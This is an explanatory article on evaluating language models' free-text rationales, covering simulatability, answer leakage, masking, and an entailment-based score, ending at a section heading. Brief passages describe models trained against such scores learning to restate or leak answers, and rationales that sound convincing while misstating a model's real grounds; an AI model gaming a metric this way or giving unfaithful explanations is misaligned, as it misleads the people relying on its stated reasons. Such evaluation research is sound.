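# Scoring Rationales by Entailment: Simulatability and the Masking of Leaked Answers

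## What it means for a rationale to make an answer predictable

A language model that answers a question can usually also write a short explanation of its answer, called a free-text rationale. Some rationales reveal almost nothing about why the model answered as it did, so researchers want a way to score them. One common criterion is simulatability, which a rationale meets if observers who read it can predict the model's answer better than observers who don't. Recruiting people to make these predictions is slow and expensive, so much of the work on the subject looks for automatic substitutes. One cheap substitute turns the question and answer into a sentence, removes the answer from the rationale, and uses an entailment model (a program that estimates whether one text supports another) to check whether the rest of the rationale still supports the sentence.

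### Rationales, and when the model writes them

The task model is the model whose answer needs explaining. CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, includes the question "While eating a hamburger with friends, what are people trying to do?" The options are "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", and a human annotator's rationale for "have fun" is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) use this example in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* to show why such questions call for free text. An older style of explanation highlights the words of the question that mattered most, but it can't supply the step from eating with friends to having a good time, because that step isn't in the question.

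Many free-text rationales don't supply such a step either. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) examined human-written rationales for CommonsenseQA. One, for a question about a basketball with a hole in it, gives the reader a useful fact, that air cannot stay in an object with a hole. Another, for a question about whom you wait alongside in a reception area, just rearranges the question around the answer "people". Of the 1,221 rationales they sorted by hand, 88% added no background knowledge.

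A task model can write its rationale before or after its answer. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) study models that answer questions about images. They write the two orders as IQ→Ea and IQ→aE, where I is the image, Q the question, E the explanation and a the answer. With IQ→Ea, the model reasons first ("chain of thought") and can use that reasoning to produce its answer. With IQ→aE, it answers and then justifies the answer. The explanation could have caused the answer only if it came first, and even then it might not have.

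### From stepping through a model to predicting it

The word "simulatability" once had a stricter meaning. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) defines a model as simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. A short decision tree might meet this definition, but no modern language model would.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed a looser test called forward simulation, in which a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts what the model will output, "regardless of the true output". The person has to predict the output correctly but no longer has to reproduce the computation. Later work adopted this looser sense.

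Early results with people were discouraging. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked online workers to guess the exact answer an image-question model would give. Workers with no practice got 21% right. Those who had first seen the model's answers on 50 practice images got 51%, largely because they had learned patterns in its answers, such as "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Explanations in the form of heat maps of the regions the model attended to, or bar charts of its confidence, did not significantly change either group's accuracy.

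Hase and Bansal (2020) used stricter controls in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. They measured each participant's accuracy before and after the explanations, and tested participants on examples that had not been explained. They also balanced the model's right and wrong predictions, so that participants could not succeed just by guessing the correct answer. Across more than 2,100 responses from 32 trained undergraduates, few of the five explanation methods clearly helped. The clearest gain, about 11 percentage points on tabular data, came from LIME, which lists the input features that pushed a prediction up or down. Participants' ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

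None of those explanations were free text. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) applied the test to free-text rationales and replaced the human observer with a trained simulator. They fine-tuned T5, a small language model, to predict the task model's answer from the question and the rationale. During training they randomly withheld one or the other, so that the same simulator could also predict from the question alone. Because the rationale here explains the same answer that the simulator has to predict, it can give that answer away, a problem called answer leakage. The paper's leakage-adjusted measure corrects for this.

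To check T5 as a substitute for a human simulator, three of the authors did the same prediction task on 600 data points. For each one, they recorded whether the rationale turned a wrong prediction into a right one, did the reverse, or changed nothing. The human and T5 results had a positive but weak rank correlation of 0.29. The rationale corrected T5's prediction in 159 cases, but it corrected the human's in only 50 of those, mostly because the human could already predict the answer from the question.

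### The accuracy difference

The basic measure has changed little since. Write x for the question, e for the rationale and ŷ for the task model's answer. Then

simulatability = Acc(ŷ | x, e) − Acc(ŷ | x)

The first term is the share of questions on which the simulator predicts ŷ correctly from the question and the rationale, and the second is the share when it predicts from the question alone. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still uses this definition, training one simulator with explanations and a baseline without them.

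Suppose a task model answers ten multiple-choice questions with at least three options each. It gets questions 1 to 7 right and 8 to 10 wrong. A simulator then makes two rounds of predictions:

| Question | Task model's answer | Simulator's prediction, question only | Simulator's prediction, question and rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct option | a wrong option |
| 2–6 | correct | correct option | correct option |
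| 7 | correct | a wrong option | correct option |
| 8–9 | wrong | correct option | task model's wrong answer |
| 10 | wrong | a different wrong option | task model's wrong answer |

The simulator matches the task model on questions 1 to 6 when it sees only the questions, for an accuracy of 0.6. With the rationales, it matches on questions 2 to 10, for an accuracy of 0.9. The rationales score 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, which is a net effect because they fixed four predictions and spoiled one.

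The score also depends on which simulator makes the prediction. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, gave language-model judges a question, the task model's answer and sometimes its rationale, and had them predict the task model's answer to a follow-up question. Rationales raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger judge's by only about 0.15, because the stronger judge already predicted well without them. A score of 0.3 therefore reflects both the rationale and the simulator, so comparing scores across simulators makes little sense.

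It isn't clear which order of generation helps more. In that experiment, on yes/no questions, reasoning-first and answer-first rationales did about equally well. But in a similar test on reading-comprehension questions, Hong and Roth's *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) found gains of 18 to 24 percentage points for reasoning-first rationales and only 3 to 4 for answer-first ones. Reasoning written by Llama-3-8B improved predictions of its own answers by 24 points and of other models' answers by 18 on average, so perhaps three quarters of the benefit came from information about the passage that would have helped predict any model's answers.

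### The task model's answer and the gold answer

All of these measures score predictions against the task model's answer rather than the gold answer, which is the one the dataset counts as correct. The two differ only when the task model is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that gold labels should not be used to judge whether an explanation reflects a model's reasoning, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones. To make the target clear to participants, the human study of yes/no questions called the model a "robot" and told them to predict the robot's answer, whatever they themselves believed.

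Language-model simulators seem to have trouble separating predicting a model's answer from solving the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had simulators predict a text classifier's outputs, with explanations attached only to the practice examples. The classifier had got half the test items wrong, so always giving the gold label would score 0.5. On several datasets the simulators scored above 0.7 knowing only the task and the class names. To reach 0.7, a simulator must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, so it was making many of the same mistakes without having seen any of the classifier's outputs. Adding explanations then changed little, and telling the simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score. Poché and colleagues suspect that the simulators mostly solve the task themselves, and they recommend over-sampling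 the task model's errors to make that model's own behavior visible.

Wiegreffe and colleagues nonetheless scored rationales by how much they helped a simulator predict the gold answer. They were adding random noise to the task model's input to see whether its answers and rationales broke down together. At high noise, the model produced strings of repeated quotation marks instead of an answer to predict, so they used the gold answer, which was always available.

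The substitution changes what the score measures. In the ten-question example, the simulator picks the gold answer on eight questions without the rationales (1 to 6, 8 and 9) and on six with them (2 to 7). The rationales' score therefore falls from +0.3 to −0.2, because on questions 8 and 9 they led the simulator to the task model's mistakes, as they should. The published figures show the same pattern. On one version of the commonsense data, human-written rationales scored +21 points, while those of a model that produced answer and rationale together scored −6. That model answered only 65% of the questions correctly, so many of its rationales presumably supported wrong answers. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge that a low score on their measure can come from a bad rationale or from a good rationale for a wrong answer.

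### Resemblance, plausibility and faithfulness

Before simulatability became common, researchers mostly scored rationales with BLEU, a machine translation measure that counts the short word sequences a text shares with a human-written reference. BLEU doesn't take the task model's answer into account. As Hase and colleagues point out, if the gold answer is A and the model answers B, a rationale supporting A will tend to score higher, even though it would lead an observer to mispredict the model's answer. There are also many good ways to explain the same answer, and scoring against a single reference rewards only the wording in that reference.

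In their own results on commonsense questions, BLEU and simulator accuracy moved in opposite directions. When the model wrote rationales without conditioning on its answer, they had a BLEU score of 6.3, and the simulator predicted the answer 81% of the time. When the model did condition on the answer, BLEU fell to 5.4 and the simulator's accuracy rose to 92%, though leaked answers probably account for some of that rise.

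BLEU rewards something closer to plausibility than to faithfulness, and it measures even plausibility badly. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. Their companion paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was correct. They worry about a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with none.

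Simulatability is related to faithfulness but differs from it. A rationale fails as an account of the model if it leads readers to an answer other than the model's. But it can lead them to the model's answer and still misstate how the model chose it. For example, a task model might pick an option because of a bias toward whichever comes first, then write a sound argument for it. A reader would predict the answer from the argument but learn nothing about the bias.

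### Natural language inference

The automatic score borrows its machinery from natural language inference, the task of deciding how two texts bear on each other. One text is the premise, which the reader takes as given, and the other is the hypothesis. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, built a collection of about 570,000 such pairs by showing workers a photo caption, without the photo, and asking for new captions that were definitely true, possibly true or definitely false of the same scene. For the premise "Two dogs are running through a field", their instructions gave these examples:

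- Entailment: "There are animals outdoors." Given the premise, this is definitely true.
- Neutral: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick." It might be true, but the premise doesn't settle it.
- Contradiction: "The pets are sitting on a couch." The dogs can't be doing both.

This is a looser standard than logical proof, since the workers could use what they knew about the world. When Bowman and colleagues collected extra judgments on about 57,000 pairs, individual annotators matched the consensus label 89% of the time, and they matched it least often on neutral pairs.

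The border between neutral and entailment matters a good deal for rationales. For example, most readers would accept the inference from the premise "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" to the hypothesis "People eating a hamburger with friends are trying to have fun." A strict reader would object that "usually" allows exceptions, and that having a good time isn't quite the same as trying to. A model trained on such pairs can represent this doubt as a probability of entailment between 0 and 1.

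## The scoring procedure: from question, answer and rationale to a probability

He and colleagues, whose paper on image questions appeared at the ACL conference in July 2026, describe a complete version of the automatic score in an appendix. They were introducing two new measures of explanation quality and used this score as their version of simulatability, an older measure, for comparison. The score uses only text, although the questions are about photographs.

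### The algorithm

The inputs are a question x, the task model's answer ŷ and the rationale e. The output is a number between 0 and 1.

1. Replace every occurrence of ŷ in e with a mask token, a placeholder that shows where the answer stood. The masked rationale is the premise.
2. Prompt a language model to merge x and ŷ into one declarative sentence. This sentence is the hypothesis.
3. Give the premise and the hypothesis to an entailment model, the verifier.
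4. Use the verifier's probability of entailment as the score.

As a formula:

score(x, ŷ, e) = P(mask(e, ŷ) entails state(x, ŷ))

Here "mask" is the replacement in step 1, "state" is the rewriting in step 2, and P is the verifier's probability. The formula uses the answer twice, to mask it in the premise and to state it in the hypothesis. The verifier therefore can't match the answer across the two texts, and a high score has to come from the rest of the rationale.

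The procedure suits short answers. On two of their three datasets, He and colleagues told the task model to answer in a single word or phrase, then asked it to explain. On the third, a set of difficult questions from many academic subjects, the model reasoned first and ended with the letter of an option. Steps 1 and 2 need the text of that option instead of its letter, because a rationale could hardly support a claim like "The organ in the picture is B."

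For step 3 they used a verifier that Sanyal, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained for *Are Machines Better at Complex Reasoning?* and designed for premises of several sentences, such as rationales. It is a language model with about 11 billion parameters, and its probability comes from the first word of its reply. The prompt gives the premise and the hypothesis and asks whether the hypothesis is correct given the premise. The score compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No":

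score = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

Suppose the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.60 and "No" a probability of 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over other words. The score is then 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. The sample code on Hugging Face's *nli-entailment-verifier-xxl* page, where anyone can download the verifier, does the same calculation from the model's raw outputs for the two words, z(Yes) and z(No):

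score = 1 / (1 + exp(z(No) − z(Yes)))

The score depends only on the difference between the two outputs. Equal outputs give 0.5, which Sanyal et al. use as the cutoff between "support" and "not support". He et al. use the probability itself, without a cutoff.

This verifier has no separate output for contradiction, because Sanyal and colleagues merged "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not support". A rationale unrelated to the answer and a rationale for the opposite answer can therefore both score close to 0.

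### The noon photograph

The main example in He and colleagues' paper is a photograph with the question "What period of the day does this photo reflect?" The options are morning, noon, afternoon and dawn. The task model answers "Noon", which is wrong, because the correct answer is afternoon. Its rationale has three sentences and uses the word "noon" twice. These are the parts that matter, with the mask token written as MASK:

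| Sentence | Before masking | After masking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "the sun is at its highest point in the sky, which is noon" | the sun is at its highest point in the sky, which is MASK |
| 2 | "the presence of a clock on the side of the building" | no change |
| 3 | "further indicating that the photo was taken at noon" | further indicating that the photo was taken at MASK |

The answer has a capital letter and the rationale's two mentions don't, so a program that does the replacement has to ignore case.

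For step 2, He and colleagues prompt GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to combine the question and the answer into one sentence. The prompt gives one example: "What is the man waiting for?" and "taxi" become "The man is waiting for taxi." For the photograph, the hypothesis would be something like "This photo reflects noon."

The score is 0.98, which means the verifier gives "Yes" 49 times the probability of "No". The score is high because the masked rationale still puts the sun at its highest point in the sky, which is close to a dictionary definition of noon. It doesn't matter that the rationale mentions a clock without giving the time. Natural language inference treats the premise as true, and the verifier has no way to detect that the photograph really shows an afternoon. The score therefore measures how well the rationale would support "noon" if everything in it were true.

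### Turning a question and its answer into a sentence

Step 2 turns the question and answer into a statement because a hypothesis has to be something that can be true or false. Demszky, Guu and Liang (2018) developed this technique before it was used to score rationales. In *Transforming Question Answering Datasets Into Natural Language Inference Datasets*, they used it to get more varied training data for entailment models. A reading-comprehension dataset supplies a passage, a question and an answer. If a program can turn "Who called Taylor?" and "Liz" into "Liz called Taylor", the passage becomes the premise and the new sentence the hypothesis. The pair is labelled as entailment if the answer is correct and as non-entailment if it is incorrect.

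They first tried to combine each question and answer into a statement with hand-written rules, but this was hard. For example, to turn "Where does Jim go to buy groceries?" and "Trader Joe's" into "Jim goes to Trader Joe's to buy groceries", the rules have to attach "where" to "go" rather than "buy", change "does go" to "goes", and add the missing "to". The right preposition or article often depends on meaning, which no simple rule covers, so the rules made errors such as "Madonna was born in August 16, 1958."

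Demszky and colleagues therefore collected about 100,000 such sentences by paying online workers to write them or to correct drafts from the rules. They hid the passage from the workers so that no extra facts from it would end up in the sentences. The same precaution matters when scoring rationales. If the converter adds a detail, the verifier will check for support for that detail too, and the score may fall even if nothing is wrong with the rationale.

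A neural network trained on these sentences got the example about Madonna's birthday right. Its output matched a worker's sentence word for word only 45 to 57% of the time, depending on the dataset, but most statements can be worded well in several ways. Human raters scored its sentences only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower for completeness than the workers' sentences, which averaged 4.8 out of 5.

Demszky and colleagues also checked the assumption behind the approach, using 2,000 pairs built from questions about film plots. Raters considered the sentence more likely true than false in over 90% of cases when it contained the correct answer, and unlikely to be true in about 80% of cases when it contained an incorrect one. Around half the pairs in each group were neither clearly entailed nor clearly contradicted, which is a good reason to report a probability and not just a verdict.

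In *Can NLI Models Verify QA Systems' Predictions?*, Chen, Choi and Durrett (2021) used conversion to check answers rather than to build datasets. They trained a larger converter, the 3-billion-parameter version of T5, on the same human-written sentences, then tested whether the passage behind a system's answer entailed the converted sentence. One question is who plays the bad guy in the television series The Good Place. The system's answer, Ted Danson, is correct, but the sentence it came from states only that Danson plays a character called Michael, not that Michael is the bad guy, so the verifier rejects the answer. A score for rationales should likewise be low when the answer is correct but the rationale doesn't state support for it.

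Chen and colleagues also tried skipping the conversion and using the original question with the answer appended as the hypothesis. An off-the-shelf entailment model did worse this way on all five of their datasets, so the conversion seems worth doing.

Both of these projects used passages written by someone else as premises, but Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark (2022) used the conversion with premises that a model generates. Their system, *Entailer*, first turns a question such as "Is the sky (A) blue (B) yellow" into the hypotheses "The sky is blue" and "The sky is yellow". It then tries to prove each hypothesis with a chain of statements that it generates and checks, and picks the answer with the best-scoring chain. The converter is an 11-billion-parameter T5, also trained on the 2018 sentences.

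By the time He and colleagues needed a converter, a general-purpose language model could do the job from a one-line instruction and one example about a taxi. This avoids training a special model, but the single example has to replace the 100,000 sentences used to train the earlier converters.

### Where the conversion goes wrong

For short factual questions, conversion errors seem to be rare. Chen and colleagues checked 300 of their verifier's mistakes by hand and attributed only 7 to the converter. But the questions were mostly "who", "what" and "where" questions, and Demszky and colleagues had removed all other types from their main source of training sentences. Even within this range, their network did best on "who" questions, where the answer can usually just replace "who". It did worst on "which" questions, where the correct sentence may need to keep part of a phrase like "which friend".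 It also did worse when the question and answer together exceeded about 20 words.

Yes/no questions are a different problem, because the answer can't simply be inserted into the sentence. If the question is "Is the man waiting for a taxi?" and the answer is "no", the hypothesis should express the answer as a negation: "The man is not waiting for a taxi." A converter that leaves out the "not" produces the opposite of the task model's answer, and a good rationale will then get a very low score. The taxi example in He and colleagues' prompt doesn't show how to handle this.

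Other projects have written prompts for yes/no questions. *Med-V1* (2026), which describes a system for checking biomedical claims, prompts for the claim that is true if the answer is "yes". *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (2022) prompted GPT-3 to write both the statement and its negation. For a question about 1,700 mail-in ballots in Texas, GPT-3 wrote one sentence saying that officials investigated them for fraud and another saying that they did not. Adding "not" doesn't always produce the right negation, however. The same prompt turns a question about whether "any votes" had been illegally counted into "Some votes were illegally counted in the election." The negation is "No votes were illegally counted", because "Some votes were not illegally counted" would be true of almost any election.

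People also tend to answer yes/no questions with more than a yes or a no. Mo, Fetahu and colleagues (2024) sorted such answers for *Controllable Decontextualization of Yes/No Question and Answers into Factual Statements*. Asked whether Sandy wanted coffee, someone might reply that she did, but only if there was cake too, that she wanted tea, or that she'd rather have water. A correct statement has to keep the condition in the first reply and the alternative in the second, and state the "no" that the third only implies. Limiting the task model's answers to a word or a phrase avoids most of these problems, but loses any conditions the model might have attached.

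Long questions are hard to convert because the converter has to fit everything into one sentence. One question that Chen and colleagues' converter got wrong opens with a full sentence about how Theodore Roosevelt formed the Progressive Party, then asks what else people called the party. The converter copied the opening sentence and left out the answer. A verifier could give that hypothesis a probability of 0.99 whether or not the answer was correct.

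In *How Correct Is Your Answer?*, Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues (2026) trained a newer converter on 8,800 examples. It reproduced the reference sentence exactly in 76.7% of test cases, and most of its other outputs kept the meaning. Questions with several sentences of background were still the hardest, since the converter has to compress all of it into a single claim. When assembling a companion set of questions for testing answers, they removed items whose correct answer was "all of the above" or "none of the above". The only obvious alternative was to write out every option in the hypothesis.

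Small qualifications can get lost as well. The conversion prompt in *CoverBench* (2024), a benchmark for checking complicated claims, includes an example question about the population of Europe to the nearest million. The answer is 741,000,000, and the converted sentence in the example keeps the words "rounded to the nearest million". Without them, the hypothesis would state an exact headcount, which no sensible premise could support.

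Converting a question and answer into a statement can hide a fault in the answer. When a system answered "How old is the vice president of the United States?" with "Mike Pence", Chen and colleagues' converter produced "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States." That statement was true at the time, and many texts would have entailed it, but it left out the question of age. The procedure of He and colleagues could have a similar problem with questions from blind and low-vision users, where the task model is instructed to reply "Unanswerable" if it lacks information. There is no natural way to merge "What color are those pants?" and "Unanswerable" into a claim about the pants.

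The remaining problem is lost context, which can occur even when the conversion is flawless. Sanyal and colleagues give the example of a question in which Alex has told some campers a scary ghost story, and which asks what Skylar will want to do next. With the option "run screaming", the hypothesis becomes "Skylar will want to run screaming next", which omits the ghost story. This did no harm in their experiments, because they used the story as the premise. But in the scoring procedure, the premise is only the masked rationale. If the rationale also omits the story because the reader already has it in the question, the verifier has to judge Skylar's reaction to an unknown event.

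Questions about images often use words like "this" and "those", which makes it even harder to turn a question and answer into a hypothesis. One question in He and colleagues' data is "What is this?", and the task model answers "downtown Toronto". The obvious hypothesis, "This is downtown Toronto", only makes sense if the rationale establishes what "this" is. Mo and colleagues dealt with the same difficulty in questions about products by having annotators replace phrases like "this monitor" with the product's full name, but a photograph from somebody's phone usually has no name to substitute.

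None of these errors is visible in the final score. A garbled hypothesis can produce the same 0.1 as a useless rationale, so anyone using the procedure on a new dataset would do well to read a sample of the converted sentences first.

### How the score differs from simulatability

Strictly speaking, simulatability is about predicting a particular model. The T5 simulator of Hase and colleagues was trained on the task model's answers, so it could learn that model's habits, including its usual mistakes. The entailment verifier has no such training and learns nothing about the task model. If two different models gave the same answer to a question with the same rationale, they would get the same score. The score describes how the question, answer and rationale fit together, and it reflects the task model only to the extent that the rationale does.

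A simulator has to choose an answer, whereas the verifier rates a single sentence. On the noon photograph, He and colleagues also ran the verifier on the other options, and "afternoon" got 0.72. The score of 0.98 for "noon" does not show how close another answer came. If "afternoon" had reached 0.99, a simulator that picked the best-supported option would have predicted the wrong answer, and the score for "noon" would still have been 0.98.

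The opposite happened with a picture of cupcakes. Asked what the white substance on top was, the task model answered "icing". The other options were butter, mayo and ice cream. The rationale scored only 0.391. But He and colleagues also calculated a separate contrastiveness score, which divides the answer's entailment probability by the total for all four options, and icing received 99.6%. An observer choosing among the four would have easily predicted the answer.

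The entailment score has no baseline, so a rationale can earn a high score by supporting an answer that was already obvious. In the cupcake example, most people would guess icing from the question and the options alone. Simulatability subtracts what an observer could predict without the rationale, so it would give this rationale little or no credit. When the hypothesis is a well-known fact, such as that metals conduct electricity, some of its probability may come from the verifier's own knowledge rather than from the premise.

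Leaving out the subtraction also changes how misleading rationales affect the score. In the earlier ten-question example, one misleading rationale canceled out one of the four predictions that the others had corrected. But an entailment score can't go below 0, so a rationale that points to the wrong answer lowers the average no more than one that contains nothing relevant.

The paper's names for the score make these differences easy to miss. The figure with the noon photograph labels the 0.98 "LAS", short for Hase and colleagues' leakage-adjusted simulatability, which is a different quantity. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) explains that LAS takes the accuracy difference separately for rationales that leak the answer and rationales that don't, then averages the two. The score in He and colleagues' appendix uses no trained simulator, takes no difference and doesn't group the rationales.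 The appendix calls it "Simulatability", which is closer but still overstates what it measures. "Entailment score" is more accurate, and the score's values aren't comparable with LAS figures from other papers.

These omissions also reduce the work needed to compute the score. A trained simulator needs a large collection of the task model's answers and rationales, and it must be retrained for each new task model. The entailment score works on the first answer a new model gives, and requires only one short request to a language model and one pass through the verifier. Unlike BLEU, it doesn't need a human-written explanation to compare against. It also doesn't need a gold answer or a list of options, so it can handle open-ended questions.

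Entailment scoring also gives each rationale a graded number. Simulatability is really a property of a set of rationales, since a single one can only score 1, 0 or −1. He and colleagues needed a score for each explanation, rather than an average over a test set, because they wanted to show it to people to help them decide whether to believe an answer about a picture they couldn't see.

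## Why a rationale that states the answer gets a high score for nothing

The noon rationale in He and colleagues' paper scored 0.98 with its answer masked. It would probably have scored at least as high unmasked, because it concludes that "the photo was taken at noon", which is almost identical to the hypothesis. That conclusion would have earned the same score without any reasons before it. Masking is meant to remove this advantage.

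### A premise that contains its conclusion

Suppose the verifier receives the rationale exactly as the task model wrote it. The score then loses its meaning in four steps:

1. The verifier treats the premise as true and judges whether the hypothesis follows.
2. The hypothesis is a sentence that gives the task model's answer to the question.
3. If any sentence in the rationale makes the same statement, the hypothesis follows from that sentence, whatever the other sentences contain.
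4. A model explaining its own answer usually states it somewhere, so most rationales that agree with their answers score close to 1.

An unmasked score can still detect a rationale that argues for a different answer, but it can't rank the rationales that argue for the given answer, which are the ones people want to compare.

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, a paper about scoring rationales that leak, compare several texts for the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. Three of them show the problem:

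| Text | Type | Does "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" follow? |
|---|---|---|
| "The answer is True." | Bare statement of the answer | Only if the reader knows the question |
| "Chuck Norris could ride a horse." | Vacuous rationale | Yes, it is the same sentence |
| "Chuck Norris is a person. Horses are bigger than people. People can ride horses." | Human-written reason | Yes, with a small inference |

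The vacuous rationale explains nothing, yet it should get the highest score. The human-written reason leaves the reader to infer what one person can do from what people in general can do, and a cautious verifier might give it a lower score for that. The bare statement "The answer is True" is enough for a simulator, which also has the question as input. The verifier has only the premise and the hypothesis, and this premise doesn't mention horses. A rationale that states the answer together with the question therefore distorts an entailment score the most.

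In *REV*, Chen and colleagues define a vacuous rationale as one that combines the question and the answer in a statement and adds nothing new. They produced these rationales with the converter that Chen, Choi and Durrett had trained to write hypotheses. It turns the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator" into "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." So the hypothesis in the scoring procedure is itself a vacuous rationale, and an unmasked score largely measures whether the task model's rationale contains one.

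Measures based on a simulator's accuracy have a similar problem, and *REV* and *RORA* both report that vacuous rationales score high on them. Ordinary rationales can also bring accuracy so close to 100% that a better rationale could hardly raise it. Hase and colleagues used e-SNLI, a set of human explanations for the caption pairs that Bowman and colleagues collected. Given a pair and its human explanation, their T5 simulator predicted the answer 98.4% of the time. With explanations that two models wrote for a particular answer, it reached 99.8% and 99.97%.

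The problem would get worse if someone trained a model to raise its score, as He and colleagues suggest doing with explanation quality scores in general. The easiest way to raise the score would be to restate the answer. When Hase and colleagues trained models to write explanations that helped a simulator, they added a penalty for explanations that gave away the answer by themselves. In one case, 75% of explanations still leaked the answer after this training, down from 86%.

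### Ways of giving the answer away

Rationales for CommonsenseQA questions show four kinds of leakage. The third example is from a model, and people wrote the others:

| Kind of leakage | Question, in brief | Answer | Rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Which Spanish-speaking North American country has great coffee? | Mexico | "Mexico is one of the largest coffee production country" |
| Restating the question with its answer | Where can a human find clothes that aren't pants? | dress shop | "dress shop can a human find clothes that aren't pants" |
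| Paraphrase | What might marathoners who push themselves too hard be prone to? | exhaustion | "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted" |
| Eliminating the other options | Where do adults use glue sticks? | office | "Adults don't go to classroom and school, and other options don't have adults" |

The paraphrase example is from Hase and colleagues, and the rest are from Sun and colleagues. A single rationale often leaks the answer in several ways. The glue stick rationale, for example, also states that adults use glue sticks in offices.

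Elimination helps an observer who can see the options, because ruling out four of five leaves only one. The verifier isn't given the options, so the statement that adults don't go to classrooms does little to support the claim that they use glue sticks in offices. Elimination can also be legitimate reasoning. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, which asks what town is known for disco, the human explanation rules out Germany because it is a country. It also includes the sentence "The town Rio de Janeiro is known for disco", which is almost word for word the vacuous rationale.

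In e-SNLI, the answer names the relation between two sentences, and an explanation can reveal it through phrasing alone. "You can not infer they are at church" reveals the answer "neutral", and "A girl is not a boy" reveals "contradiction", although neither explanation contains the label.

Even the order of a rationale's sentences can leak the answer. Sun and colleagues noticed this in ECQA, a set of explanations for CommonsenseQA that cover every option and always start with the correct one. The researchers trained a T5 model to answer the questions with these explanations attached to 5% of the training examples. The model learned to rely on what came first, so it got 94% of test questions right when the test explanations kept their original order, but only 77% when the researchers shuffled the sentences.

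### How often human explanations leak

Hase and colleagues estimated that about 85% of the human explanations in CoS-E, an earlier set for CommonsenseQA, leak the answer, as do about 97% of those in e-SNLI. They counted an explanation as leaking if their T5 simulator could predict the answer from the explanation alone. This broad definition includes explanations with reasons so good that only one answer fits them. It also includes some explanations for which the simulator guessed correctly by chance, since it always had to choose one of three possible answers in both datasets.

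Three of the authors checked this measure on their sample of 600 data points, and their judgments matched T5's on 468. They found leaks in 88% of the explanations T5 had flagged as leaking and in 41% of those it had not. If those rates held for the human explanations in CoS-E, people would find leaks in about 81% of them, close to T5's 85%. For e-SNLI, the figure would be about 87%. These estimates are rough because the sample mixed both datasets and included model-generated explanations.

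Sun and colleagues got lower figures for CoS-E by asking people directly. Their annotators judged that 43% of 120 CoS-E explanations and 83% of the ECQA explanations for the same questions leaked the answer. The annotators often disagreed, and a second round on the same questions gave 52% and 89%. In a more reliable test on 100 questions, people saw the options and the explanation but not the question, and could reply "cannot tell". They picked the correct answer for 43% of CoS-E explanations and 78% of ECQA ones.

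Part of the gap between 85% and 43% probably comes from differences in the data. Hase and colleagues used the first version of CoS-E, which has three options per question. Sun and colleagues used a later version with five options. About a fifth of the explanations in that version are stock phrases unrelated to the question, such as "This word is most relevant", which neither leak the answer nor explain it.

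Sun and colleagues' hand-sorting of 1,221 CoS-E explanations also shows how leakage relates to content:

| | Adds background knowledge | Adds none |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer | 82 (6.7%) | 547 (44.8%) |
| Doesn't leak | 59 (4.8%) | 533 (43.7%) |

Of the 141 explanations that add knowledge, 82 also leak the answer, so discarding every leaking explanation would lose more than half of the useful ones. But 87% of the leaking explanations add no knowledge, and these would be hard to distinguish from the 82 that do using an unmasked score.

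### What crowd raters reward

Human ratings track leakage too, so they don't avoid the problem. Hase and colleagues had online workers rate explanations from 1 to 5, using 200 examples from each dataset. For each example, the workers saw one human explanation and four written by models, in random order and without labels. The instructions told them to give low ratings to explanations that only repeated the question or the answer. After removing careless workers' responses, the researchers had 902 left.

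On both datasets, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the simulator, T5, could get the answer from the explanation alone. In a regression, this added 0.21 points to the rating on CommonsenseQA and 0.27 on the caption pairs. Getting the answer from the question and explanation together added 0.14 points on CommonsenseQA, which was not statistically significant, and 0.20 on the caption pairs.

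An explanation with strong reasons deserves a high rating, and it also lets a simulator predict the answer without seeing the question. This may partly explain why explanations that gave away the answer were rated higher, though the workers may also have rewarded some for stating the answer, despite their instructions. The difference was small on CommonsenseQA, where the average rating was 2.58 for explanations that gave away the answer and 2.44 for the others.

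People seem able to recognize an empty explanation when the task draws attention to it. Sun and colleagues wrote vacuous rationales for 100 questions from each dataset and asked people whether they would use the vacuous rationale or the existing human explanation to explain the answer to someone without the background knowledge. For ECQA, people chose the existing explanation 73% of the time and the vacuous one 9% of the time. For CoS-E, they rejected both 92% of the time. A direct comparison like this seems to be a better check on an automatic score than a rating scale.

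### Explaining an answer the model has already seen

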